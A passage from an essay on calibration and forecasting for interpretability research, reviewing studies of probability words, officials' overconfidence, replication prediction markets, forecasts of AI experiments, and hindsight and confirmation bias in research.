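People who had received an hour of training, worked in teams or answered more questions could make finer distinctions. Education, numeracy and thinking style made no clear difference once the researchers took account of forecasting skill. But the participants were volunteers, and they only predicted future events, on average 76 days before a question closed, and did not judge explanations of things that had already happened.

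### What people mean by "likely"

Treating "high confidence" as 83% also assumes that everyone agrees on what the phrase means. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped produce the estimate, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. He later recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a senior reader at the State Department had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

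Readers can make the opposite mistake. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance of success at about 30%. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he thought the odds were good.

Kent tried to fix the meanings of probability words. He began with 11 levels of probability, decided that the evidence didn't justify such sharp distinctions, and settled on five, centred on 7%, 30%, 50%, 75% and 93%. The ranges around those figures leave out everything between 12% and 20%. Kent also lists "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not", which is 30% in the table, but "unlikely" is about 25% in a note to readers. Some colleagues, whom he called "poets", thought the exercise gave language a bogus precision.

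One of Kent's rules would suit interpretability well. He used "possible" only for things that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody could estimate, and he banned modifiers such as "serious". A researcher who has found one explanation for a behaviour, and has no idea how many others would fit, could use "possible" the same way.

Readers may not follow official definitions of probability words. David Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other terms. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) built scales from evidence about what people take the words to mean. Readers understood these better than the scales used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and by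 American and British intelligence. A laboratory that wants to keep using words could build a scale from how its own readers interpret them, or print a percentage beside each word.

### What numbers do to readers and forecasters

Stating a percentage might still backfire if it makes a guess look like a measurement. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this with 407 national security officials and 3,017 people recruited online. Participants read about decisions such as whether to attempt a hostage rescue. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at a certain compound, while others read that there was a 65% chance.

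Briefings that used numbers made some groups more cautious and none more eager to act. Among 199 officials, numbers lowered average support for the rescue from 5.3 to 4.5 on a seven-point scale and raised support for waiting for more information from 3.1 to 4.1. The online participants also became more cautious. Among 208 other officials, the overall change in support was too small to distinguish from chance.

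It isn't clear that the numbers caused the caution. In the verbal version of the rescue scenario, the mission was "unlikely" to hurt civilians, and in the numerical version it had a 35% chance of hurting them. The researchers chose 35% to match an official scale, but an earlier review of how people use such terms found that "unlikely" meant about 16%. Readers of the numerical version may have thought the mission was more dangerous. Either way, the experiment is good evidence against the idea that numbers make readers more willing to take risks. If the same holds for incident reports, a stated 65% should encourage readers to ask for another test.

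The second experiment found some harm to the people who produced the numbers. Participants judged 35 statements about world affairs, using either percentages or seven phrases. To compare the two groups, the researchers converted the answers to the same seven levels. The comparison could therefore show whether using numbers made people's judgments too extreme, but not whether finer numbers carried more information.

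Officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used words, and for online participants the gap was 11%. Under other scoring methods, the gap ranged from 4% to 17%. People who used numbers gave more extreme answers. Officials' estimates were on average 26 percentage points from 50% when they used numbers and 19 points when they used words. The weakest forecasters accounted for most of the loss in accuracy. Among people with better-than-average scores for their group, using numbers made no clear difference.

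This conflicts less with the tournament results than it might seem to, because tournament forecasters chose to take part and could revise their answers, whereas the officials were answering a long list of survey questions. A researcher who attaches a percentage to every small experiment in a busy day may be more like the officials, which is another reason to save numbers for predictions worth a minute's thought.

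Avoiding numbers does not prevent overconfidence, however. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 military and civilian officials. Statements that some officials gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and statements that others called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time. The average Brier score was 0.28, and most officials would have done better by answering 50% to everything. They could tell more likely statements from less likely ones, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit.

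Friedman also found that people tended to believe whichever claim they read. Some officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, while others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two averages should add up to about 100%, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110%.

An interpretability team could use this check even when nobody can yet tell what the features do. It could ask half its members how likely it is that a feature helps to produce an answer, and the other half how likely it is that the feature does not. If the two averages usually add up to well over 100% across a few dozen features, the team is giving too much probability to whichever hypothesis it is asked about.

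### Who becomes well calibrated

These officials were unusually overconfident, but when Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips reviewed decades of research in *Calibration of Probabilities* (1976), they found overconfidence in most tasks. People also acted as though they could make much finer distinctions than they could. When researchers asked for ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time, 20% to 50% of the true values fell outside. An interpretability researcher who gives a range for how much of a model's behaviour her explanation will account for should probably widen it.

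Weather forecasters were the main exception. In 1906 the astronomer W. Ernest Cooke had proposed attaching a number to every weather prediction, and by the 1970s American forecasters had been stating probabilities daily for years. They were quite well calibrated, and the reviewers thought experience might explain this. However, when forecasters gave ranges for quantities such as the next day's high temperature, the reviewers couldn't tell whether their good calibration came from experience, training, special instructions or the nature of the task.

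Practice can improve some parts of a forecaster's score much more easily than others. The review describes a formula by the meteorologist Allan Murphy that splits the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − resolution

*Uncertainty* depends only on how often the claims came true overall. *Miscalibration* is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often claims given that probability came true. *Resolution*, which measures discrimination, is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the overall frequency.

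Ben and Carla, the invented forecasters from earlier, both judged ten claims, six of which were true, so the uncertainty is 0.24 for both. Ben's miscalibration is 0 and his resolution is 0.04, so his score is 0.24 + 0 − 0.04 = 0.20. Carla's miscalibration is 0.198 and her resolution is 0.24, so her score is 0.24 + 0.198 − 0.24 = 0.198, or about 0.20. If Carla kept up this pattern over many claims, a trainer could help her greatly by telling her to use more extreme numbers.

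Training mostly seems to give the kind of help Carla needs. Friedman had some officials spend about two minutes reading that their predecessors had been overconfident. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who hadn't read this, and 91% of the improvement came from expressing less certainty. That is a good improvement for two minutes of reading, though 0.274 is still worse than they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

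The Good Judgment Project's one-hour training covered topics such as base rates (how often similar events have happened before) and produced lasting improvements. Trained people in teams scored 0.136 and untrained people working alone scored 0.189, but that difference reflects teamwork as well as training.

Whether people can carry calibration learned in one subject over to another is much less certain. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people repeated feedback on their probability judgments and found that most of the learning came right after the first round. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants were already using probabilities quite well on some tasks before the training.

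Friedman's recent experiment doesn't show whether the warning's benefit lasts or extends to other kinds of question, because the officials answered the same kind of question as their predecessors, immediately after reading it. He recommends testing people repeatedly to find out whether the benefit lasts. An interpretability researcher who practises on trivia or elections will probably learn what overconfidence feels like, but she shouldn't assume that 80% of the hypotheses about neural networks to which she assigns 80% will now be true.

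### Physicists' error bars

Knowing a subject well doesn't guarantee good calibration. In 1986, Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared old measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light, with newer, more precise ones. They counted how often a new result was more than 2.3 standard deviations from the old one. If the old error bars had been accurate and the errors had followed a bell curve, this would have happened only about 2% of the time. But new results often fell outside the old error bars. Measurements of the speed of light between 1935 and 1941 agreed with each other but were 17 kilometres per second too low. One possible explanation is that researchers look harder for mistakes when a result disagrees with earlier ones.

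*Not Normal* (2016), which compares reported uncertainties across sciences, concludes that errors from mistakes and unknown problems appear to follow a power law, so very large errors are far more common than a bell curve would suggest. A bell curve predicts errors of more than five standard deviations in fewer than one in a million measurements. Medical researchers generally estimated their uncertainties about as well as physicists did, though physicists' estimates improved faster.

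Error bars in interpretability, like those in physics, don't account for mistakes in the design of an experiment. The confidence intervals on Gemini's safety tests, for instance, couldn't cover the possibility that a test was badly designed. Physicists can discover such mistakes when someone measures the same constant more precisely. Interpretability researchers did something similar when they re-examined the Othello network, but they often move on to a newer model before anyone has checked the explanation of the old one.

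### What carries over to interpretability

Some people object that a one-off event can't have a probability, and a hypothesis about one mechanism in one network may seem an extreme case. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note the reply that every event is unique in some way, and that how unique it is depends on which events it is compared with. The forecasting tournaments support this reply, because people predicted many of the questions well even though they were about particular elections and conflicts. However, the organisers wrote each question so that judges could eventually record an answer, and the forecasters answered many questions.

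Some predictions in interpretability come much closer to these conditions than others:

| What someone predicts | Many similar questions? | Prompt answers? | Clear answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain tomorrow | Yes | Within a day | Yes |
| A geopolitical event | To some extent | Usually within months | Yes, if the question is precise |
| The result of a patching experiment | Yes, within a project | Often within hours | Yes, with a threshold set in advance |
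| The mechanism behind a behaviour | Few | Sometimes after years, or never | Often disputed |

Interpretability may be a better field than geopolitics for practising calibration, at least on predictions about experimental results, because a team can run dozens of patching experiments in a week and check each prediction the same day. The team should also record predictions for routine experiments. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that nobody can look well calibrated on a set of deceptive questions, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. A team that records predictions only for experiments with surprising results would create such a set.

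Mechanisms meet none of the three conditions well. Practice with patching results might help a researcher judge how likely a result is if her explanation is true. But she would need to revisit old explanations to learn how often those that pass her tests later turn out to be wrong. The 1980 training experiment gives little reason to assume that her skill with experimental results would carry over to this by itself.

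Until someone collects that evidence, a few levels are probably enough for credences in mechanisms. Rounding to seven categories reduced ordinary forecasters' accuracy very little, even on questions with much better feedback, so readers should treat 63% as "about 60%". Very high credences need more justification, even though precision is most valuable near the ends of the scale. A researcher who gives a mechanism 99% leaves only 1% for software bugs, misleading prompts and explanations she hasn't thought of.

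## How well researchers foresee the results of experiments

Most calibration studies have asked people to forecast elections, conflicts or the weather. Others have asked them to predict research results, which is closer to what an interpretability researcher does when she assigns a probability to the result of a patching experiment. In most of this second group, the forecasts were somewhat informative, but people expected more positive results than the experiments produced.

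### The size of effects in social science

On the Social Science Prediction Platform, researchers post a study and invite other people to forecast its results. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed all 100 projects posted from 2020 to 2024. By the platform's count, these projects had received 53,298 forecasts from more than 4,700 people, and 66 of the projects had results. People overestimated treatment effects on average, but the average forecast still predicted the actual effect quite well.

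A team that has a record of this kind of error can correct for it. Suppose an interpretability team predicts how far each of thirty patches will lower a model's accuracy. The forecasts average 25 percentage points and the results average 15. The team could multiply its next forecasts by 0.6, which would leave the order of the patches unchanged. DellaVigna and Vivalt similarly suggest shrinking forecasts and giving more weight to people who have been accurate before.

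Covering every posted project avoids a weakness of the emergent misalignment survey, in which the researchers asked for predictions when they already had a striking result. But the social scientists still chose which studies to post, and a third of the projects have no results in the data.

Academics were slightly more accurate than non-academics, but experts in a study's field were no more accurate than other forecasters. A panel of motivated repeat forecasters, who are paid and answer most of the surveys on the platform (Vivalt, 2025), did better. People who were accurate on one study also tended to be accurate on others. For social trends, however, researchers who had published on a topic predicted it better, according to UCLA Anderson Review. An interpretability team would do well to track each person's accuracy instead of assuming that its most experienced member predicts best.

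### Whether a published finding will replicate

In a replication, researchers repeat a study with new data, usually to check whether the effect is still statistically significant and in the same direction. SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, tried to replicate 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 49% of them replicated, so someone who predicted the same outcome for every paper would have been right about half the time.

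*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) compared two ways of collecting forecasts for 3,000 papers. In one, people answered surveys and traded assets whose value depended on the replication results. In the other, groups discussed each claim before the organisers combined their estimates. When checked against 37 replications, the markets were right 73% of the time and the discussion groups 68%, a difference of about two studies.

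Both methods had an *AUC* of 0.76. AUC measures discrimination, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen finding that replicated had received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

A smaller study, *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026), got weaker results. People forecast, in a prediction market and a survey, whether findings from well-known experiments in psychology and decision-making would replicate. The market and the survey were each right about 18 of the 28 findings (64%). Sixteen findings replicated, so predicting "yes" every time would have been right 57% of the time. The Brier scores were 0.22 for the market and 0.24 for the survey, while giving every finding a 57% chance would have scored 0.245.

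Some of the market's error came from overestimating how often studies would replicate. Its prices averaged 70%, and lowering them all by 13 points would have improved its score by about 0.017 (0.13²). Earlier markets had overestimated the replication rate by 14 points on average, so future forecasters could reasonably make a similar correction in advance.

Chandrashekar and colleagues also describe a much simpler way to predict which findings will replicate, using the original p-value (the probability of getting data at least as extreme if there were no effect). In the earlier projects, 74% of findings with an original p-value below 0.005 replicated, compared with 28% of the other significant findings. This rule had a correlation of 0.46 with the outcomes, not far below the 0.58 for market prices. Before an interpretability researcher trusts her intuition about which results will hold up,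 she could compare it with a similarly simple rule, such as expecting the largest effects on the first twenty prompts to hold on the next hundred.

Automated forecasts of replication have a mixed record. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, report that SCORE's own systems failed to distinguish findings that replicated from those that didn't. Chakravorti and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, found that adding people to artificial prediction markets usually matched or improved the forecasts. In 2025 the Center for Open Science launched a public competition in which teams built models to give each claim a probability:

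| Round | Claims scored | Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | Gap in replication rate between the top-rated and bottom-rated fifths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 45 points |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 32 points |

These results count only each team's best model in each round, which overstates how well the teams did. Even so, no team in the first round did better than answering 50% to every question would have.

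In the third round, the models still discriminated fairly well, but their calibration got worse. The claims now came from a project on health behaviour, and 46% of them replicated, compared with 55% in the second round. The Center suggests that teams had become used to the higher rate. That explains at most a little of the decline, because someone who answered 54% every time would have scored about 0.255, only slightly worse than 0.25. Findings with the highest forecasts replicated much less often than predicted, so overconfidence probably mattered more. The sample was also small. An interpretability team that moves to a new model could keep most of its discrimination but lose its calibration.

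### When confidence is a guide to accuracy

On the social science platform, people who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. Experts in the natural sciences showed the opposite pattern in *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), which turned recent studies in physics, chemistry and biology into 405 questions about what an experiment had found. Experts answered questions in their own subfields and got about 20% right. Only 40% of the questions were multiple-choice, and the others asked for a number within a set range or a written prediction. Someone who guessed on the multiple-choice questions and got everything else wrong would score between 10% and 13%.

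The experts also rated how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. They were right on about 5% of the questions they rated least feasible and about 80% of those they rated most feasible. Their average accuracy was 20%, so if they got at least 5% right at every other level, at most a fifth of their answers had the top rating.

The 15 language models in the study answered between 14% and 26% of the questions correctly, and their accuracy stayed at around 20% whatever confidence or feasibility they stated. They did better on questions that the human experts had rated feasible, which suggests that the experts' ratings reflected the questions themselves and not just the experts' own knowledge. The newest models tested were from late 2025, so current models may be better at judging when their predictions are reliable.

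A likely reason for the conflict between the two studies is that confidence can vary between people as well as between questions. Vivalt was able to follow individual forecasters across studies, and says that overconfident people account for the negative result. Suppose that Dana and Erik each make 100 predictions. Dana is nearly always confident, while Erik rarely is:

| | Right when confident | Right when unsure |
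|---|---|---|
| Dana | 45 of 90 (50%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Erik | 9 of 10 (90%) | 63 of 90 (70%) |
| Both together | 54 of 100 (54%) | 67 of 100 (67%) |

Each forecaster is more accurate when confident. But Dana, the less accurate forecaster, made most of the confident predictions, so in the combined data the confident predictions are less accurate than the rest.

The questions also differed. Some outcomes in *SciPredict* followed from established principles, and experts could recognise which ones. The effects of social programmes rarely follow from such principles, so people may have less to base their confidence on.

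If this explanation is right, an interpretability team should pay attention when a researcher says that one of her predictions is more likely to be right than another. The team should be much more careful about siding with whoever sounds most confident in a meeting, unless it knows how often that person's confident predictions come true.

### Forecasts of AI experiments

Forecasting has become more useful in AI research now that automated agents propose experiments faster than anyone can run them. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) treats prediction as a way for an agent with a limited budget to choose which experiments to run.

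In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) had 25 experts in natural language processing predict which of two research ideas, such as two methods for jailbreaking a model, would do better on a set of benchmarks. The experts judged 45 pairs of ideas in groups of five. The majority answer was right for 22 pairs (48.9%), no better than chance. Counting only the best expert on each topic gave 60%, but the researchers picked these experts after seeing their scores on the same pairs.

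The experts didn't agree much either. Each one matched the majority of their group 75% of the time. Five people tossing coins would match it 69% of the time, because each person's vote helps to decide the majority. In a separate test on pairs of ideas where the more mathematically complex one had done worse, complexity often misled people. Researchers who find an elegant mathematical account of a network could make the same mistake.

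Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it summaries of related papers. It got 29 of the 45 pairs right (64.4%), and 77% of the full test set of 1,585. Models without this fine-tuning, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than chance. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar gain for a much smaller model, which went from 20% to 77% after training. Guessing would get 50%, so the 20% is probably due more to unusable answers than to bad judgment.

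With only 45 pairs, the experts' true accuracy could easily be anywhere between 35% and 63%. They spent an average of nine minutes on each prediction, while a researcher choosing her next project might think about it for weeks. The study is good evidence that reading two summaries isn't enough, but weaker evidence of what people can foresee in their own work.

People did a little better at predicting benchmark scores. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2026) gave six graduate students and a professor descriptions of tasks, without the dataset names, and asked what accuracy a model had achieved. Across 140 predictions, people were off by an average of 19.6 percentage points. Guessing the average score every time would have given an average error of 21.7 points, although a forecaster wouldn't have known that average in advance. GPT-5's average error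 was 13.6 points.

GPT-5's error in predicting the accuracy scores in the main dataset fell as its stated confidence rose, to as little as 9.9 points on its most confident predictions. In a smaller test on newly released papers, its average error was 14.0 points overall and 9.3 on the more confident predictions. This differs from the *SciPredict* result, perhaps because a new benchmark usually resembles older ones whose scores are in a model's training data. If so, a model's stated confidence may be more informative for a standard probing experiment than for a mechanism nobody has described before.

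*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched experienced researchers' preferences on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Nearly all the other models scored too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing.

The researchers agreed only 53% of the time at first. Agreement rose to 68% after they had discussed the proposals in pairs and Baig and colleagues had kept only the strongly felt preferences. It reached 77% on pairs with a clear gap in scores. Confidence therefore helped predict whether other people would agree, but it could still be a poor guide to which project would succeed, because nobody carried out the proposals.

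Models look much better when they can run experiments and learn from the results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI research, and a separate coding agent ran the experiments they designed. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing power to match the best human expert on each task (an estimated 2.3-fold advantage, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A researcher can make a poor first guess and still do well on such a task if she chooses informative experiments and interprets them correctly. This supports Nanda's view that false beliefs do little harm in exploration when feedback comes quickly.

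None of these tests scores a probability for a mechanism, but OpenAI's Bio-Probe comes closer. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Stephen Turner, 2026) describes the test, which is based on 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then gives a probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. It can't have memorised the results because they are private. Interpretability teams could build a similar test by exchanging unpublished results, and give it to people as well as models, but they would need far more than 21 results to measure calibration.

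### Forecasting one's own study

Nearly all of these forecasters were predicting other people's work. A researcher who rates her favourite hypothesis has more information than they did, but also more reason to hope it is true. The closest evidence on how people forecast their own studies comes from doctors and scientists who lead clinical trials. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) asked investigators who had recently registered a trial for three probabilities: that its main result would be statistically significant in favour of the treatment, that it would recruit as many patients as planned, and that it would finish on time.

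| Forecast | Trials | Average forecast | How often it happened | Brier score | Brier score from past trials' rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive main result | 104 | 60% | 43% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 79% | 43% | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Finishing on time | 536 | 72% | 13% | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.55 |

The second Brier score is what someone would get by always predicting the success rate of similar trials. On recruitment and timing, this would have been far more accurate than asking the investigators. They were very poor at predicting when they would finish, and they could hardly tell which trials would be late. Steinhardt may do so much better because he logs how long each task takes, though his tasks are also much shorter.

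The forecasts of the main result are more encouraging because their AUC of 0.76 matches that of the crowds in SCORE, even though they scored no better than answering 50% every time. Murphy's formula shows how both can be true. With 43% of the trials positive, the uncertainty is about 0.246. Miscalibration added 0.064, so resolution must have been about 0.06 to bring the total back to 0.25. Without the miscalibration, the investigators would have scored roughly 0.19. Their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of their resolution, as it did for Friedman's officials.

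Only about 17% of the investigators replied, and they may not be typical. Each gave only one forecast of each kind, so the study can measure the calibration of the group but not of any individual. The 104 trials with a main result were the quicker ones to report, and if positive results come out sooner, the study may understate investigators' optimism.

Investigators overestimated their chance of a positive result by about 16 points, and the outsiders in the replication markets were too optimistic by 13 or 14. The comparison is rough because the fields and questions differ, but it gives little reason to think that asking a colleague with no stake in the hypothesis would remove most of the optimism.

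A researcher can learn more from her own record. Suppose she tested her favourite hypotheses in forty experiments, gave her predicted result a 70% probability each time, and was right in twenty. The next time she is inclined to say 70%, she should probably say about 50%. With only forty experiments, her true success rate could easily be anywhere from 35% to 65%, but that whole range is below 70%.

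## Whether committing to a prediction helps or harms exploration

A researcher who logs her predictions can check how often she is right, but writing down a hypothesis and a probability may also change how she works afterwards. It could help her notice surprises or make her look for evidence that she was right. Psychologists have found signs of both, though mostly in studies of historical events, police files and health data rather than neural networks.

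### Remembering what one expected

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to think, after learning an outcome, that one would have predicted it. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about unfamiliar historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. He then asked those he had told how likely that ending would have seemed to someone who didn't know it. They gave higher probabilities than the people who hadn't been told.

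*Self-related motivational aspects of hindsight bias in soccer athletes* describes the two usual ways to study hindsight bias. In a hypothetical design, like Fischhoff's, people who know the outcome say what they would have predicted. In a memory design, people make a prediction, learn the outcome, and then try to recall their prediction. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found the bias in both designs within a single experiment.

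The memory design is closer to what happens when a researcher states a credence and doesn't write it down. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people stated their expectations in advance, but their recollections shifted towards the outcome by an average of 7.2 points. However, they rated the outcomes as less foreseeable after learning them than before, so knowing an outcome doesn't distort every judgment in the same direction.

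A shift of this size could badly mislead a forecaster about her own skill. Ana, the invented forecaster from earlier, gave 60% to all ten patching claims, and six came true. If her memory shifted by seven percentage points, she would recall giving 67% to the true claims and 53% to the false ones. Her Brier score would appear to be 0.18 instead of 0.24, and she would wrongly think she had distinguished the true claims from the false ones. Even though she had stated her probabilities, she would need to look them up to avoid this mistake.

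Hindsight bias may be worse for busy people. *Memory load of information encoded amplifies the magnitude of hindsight bias* is a small study that found a larger bias when people had more to remember. A researcher who runs dozens of experiments in a day therefore especially needs a log, but has little time to keep one. She can also misremember what she did. *Towards open, reliable, and transparent ecology and evolutionary biology* warns that someone who tried several analyses may remember only the significant results a few months later.

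These studies are good support for Turner's hope of learning where his team could foresee results. But they tested people's memories and judgments, not whether people with a written record later choose better experiments.

### Registered reports

*Preregistration* means recording hypotheses, predictions or analyses before seeing the results. In a *registered report*, a journal also reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

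Registered reports commit researchers to a prediction in advance, but they also change what gets published, and either effect could contribute to the gap. Suppose 100 teams each record an honest prediction and 44 of them turn out to be right. If every team publishes, 44% of the papers are positive. If all 44 successful teams publish but only two of the other 56 do, 44 of the 46 papers are positive, or 96%. Selective publication could therefore produce the whole gap without anyone changing a prediction. Many of the registered reports were also replications, which people often run because they doubt the original finding.

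If researchers preregister a study without a journal's promise to publish it, they can still leave disappointing results unpublished. Turner's promise to publish whatever his team found addressed this problem more directly than his questionnaire did.

In *A survey on how preregistration affects the research workflow*, researchers reported that preregistration had improved their hypotheses, study designs and analysis plans, but had made projects longer and more stressful. These are researchers' impressions of their own work, and they don't show whether the findings were more reliable.

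### Naming a suspect too early

*Recipe for Bias* (O'Brien, 2009) explains that people who have formed a hypothesis tend to look for evidence in its favour, question evidence against it, and read ambiguous evidence as support. They may not realise they are doing this, which is known as *confirmation bias*.

O'Brien tested this in experiments with a mock police file, described in Overcoming Bias' *The Butler Did It, of Course!* Halfway through the file, participants said who they thought had committed the murder, and nearly all named the obvious suspect. A stronger suspect appeared in the second half, but they still tended to favour the first. People who had named a suspect early were more biased than those who hadn't, both in how they read ambiguous evidence and in which leads they wanted to follow.

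She also tried several ways of reducing the bias:

| What participants did or expected | Effect on the bias |
|---|---|
| Explained how their suspect might be innocent | Reduced it to the level of people who had named nobody |
| Named two more suspects | None |
| Expected others to judge how well they had reasoned, not whether they were right | None |
| Expected to have to persuade someone of their hypothesis | Made it worse |

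The last result is a reason to be cautious about public predictions. A researcher who announces a mechanism and expects to defend it at the next lab meeting is in much the same position as the participants who expected to persuade someone. Turner tried to make wrong predictions less embarrassing, and this may therefore have helped his team's research as well as its morale.

The second result seems to count against Nanda's advice to name a rival hypothesis. But Nanda also wants researchers to ask how well each observation fits both hypotheses, and people can easily skip this step after writing down two more names. The psychologist Eric Rassin tested a pen-and-paper tool for investigators to make this comparison. It reduced bias in one study, but *What happened and what proves you wrong?* (Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later study failed to replicate the effect. It also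 notes that several studies of rival scenarios couldn't properly test whether considering them reduces bias, because the participants weren't biased to begin with.

Lenz and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 293 current and future German police officers. They read about a real murder for which a Dutch court had convicted an innocent man. Half named the most likely culprit, and half described two possible versions of what had happened. All then learned that the man would have had at most seven minutes to commit the crime. Within each half, some listed how this evidence supported their first answer, and others listed how it contradicted that answer.

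None of these instructions made the officers more accurate. In all four groups, the innocent man's average guilt rating was between 42 and 45 on a scale from 0 to 100. In a pilot study, the first part of the file hadn't made people clearly more suspicious of him than of an unknown attacker, so there may have been little bias to remove.

The instructions did seem to change what the officers wanted to do next. Those who had looked for contradictions proposed more steps that could prove an assumption wrong, and those who had described two scenarios proposed more steps to establish what had happened. This effect would be useful to an exploring researcher, whose next experiment may matter more than her current opinion, but the evidence for it is weak. A second coder agreed with the first on only 51% to 56% of the classifications checked, and both effects faded when the researchers excluded officers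 who hadn't followed the instructions.

O'Brien's counter-argument is still the most promising of these remedies, and it takes little effort. A researcher who assigns a 70% probability to "this head copies the name" could add a sentence on how she might be wrong, such as "the head may respond to any capitalised word", and then test that first.

### The gorilla in the data

A hypothesis can also distract people from things unrelated to it. Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, gave students invented data on the body mass index of 1,786 people and the steps each took in a day. One group had to test three hypotheses, such as whether men and women differed in their average number of steps, and say whether they could conclude anything else. The other group only had to say what they concluded from the data. Anyone who plotted steps against body mass index saw a picture of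 a waving gorilla.

Students without hypotheses found the gorilla more often than students with them, with an odds ratio of 4.8. Yanai and Lercher describe them as almost five times more likely to find it, but an odds ratio exaggerates the difference in likelihood when an outcome is common. For example, if 27% of the students with hypotheses had found the gorilla, an odds ratio of 4.8 would mean that 64% of the others did, or 2.4 times the rate.

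The analysis covered only 33 students, so the result (p = 0.034) might not have been significant if one or two of them had behaved differently. The students with hypotheses also had a longer assignment, so they may have missed the gorilla because they ran out of time or felt they had finished, rather than because a hypothesis had narrowed their attention.

Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), in *The data-hypothesis relationship*, objected more fundamentally that nobody explores data without some expectation of what might matter. They also thought the gorilla was a poor stand-in for a discovery. They discuss an experiment in which 83% of radiologists looking for lung nodules missed a gorilla 48 times the size of a nodule. The radiologists would presumably have found it if asked to look for anything unusual, but a gorilla has no bearing on health, just as a gorilla-shaped cloud is of no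 interest to a meteorologist. Everyone also recognises a gorilla, whereas a scientific discovery is usually hard to recognise.

Yanai and Lercher replied in *The data-hypothesis conversation* that this defines "hypothesis" so broadly that it covers every thought. They had used the word to mean an idea that someone sets out to test, and they agreed that explorers need a lot of background knowledge. The gorilla was only a way to tell whether students had plotted the data.

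The two sides also disagreed about an electrical current in the heart. Denis Noble, one of the critics, had worked with a team that studied the current and nicknamed it "funny" because it behaved unexpectedly. Yanai and Lercher used it as an example of data leading to a new idea. In *Data bias* (2021), Noble and his co-authors answered that the current had seemed strange only because an existing model predicted that it would reverse direction under certain conditions, and it didn't. They concluded that people blinded by a hypothesis need a better hypothesis.

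Interpretability has examples for both sides. Nanda discovered that the Othello network stores its board in terms of "mine" and "yours" while looking at individual neurons, not while testing that hypothesis. But Lindsey and colleagues were surprised to find "rabbit" active at the line break because they had expected their model to improvise. Turner's team also had clear expectations, but at first dismissed the mazes that didn't fit them.

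The students could easily have avoided their mistake by plotting the data, but many answered all three questions without doing so. A researcher can avoid the same mistake by plotting the data before she tests anything, and by setting aside time afterwards to look for patterns her hypotheses don't cover.

### Preregistration for exploratory work

*The preregistration revolution* (Nosek et al., 2018) argued that researchers often mistake explanations they thought of after seeing the data for predictions. Preregistration keeps the two apart, which stops people from presenting an exploratory finding as a successful test but still lets them explore. *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (Szollosi et al., 2020) replied that the real problem is often weak theory, which preregistration does nothing to improve.

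Both arguments apply to interpretability. If a researcher finds a promising attention head after checking 200 of them, readers should know that she didn't predict which one it would be. But if a randomised network would also produce the predicted result, preregistering it only makes a weak test look rigorous.

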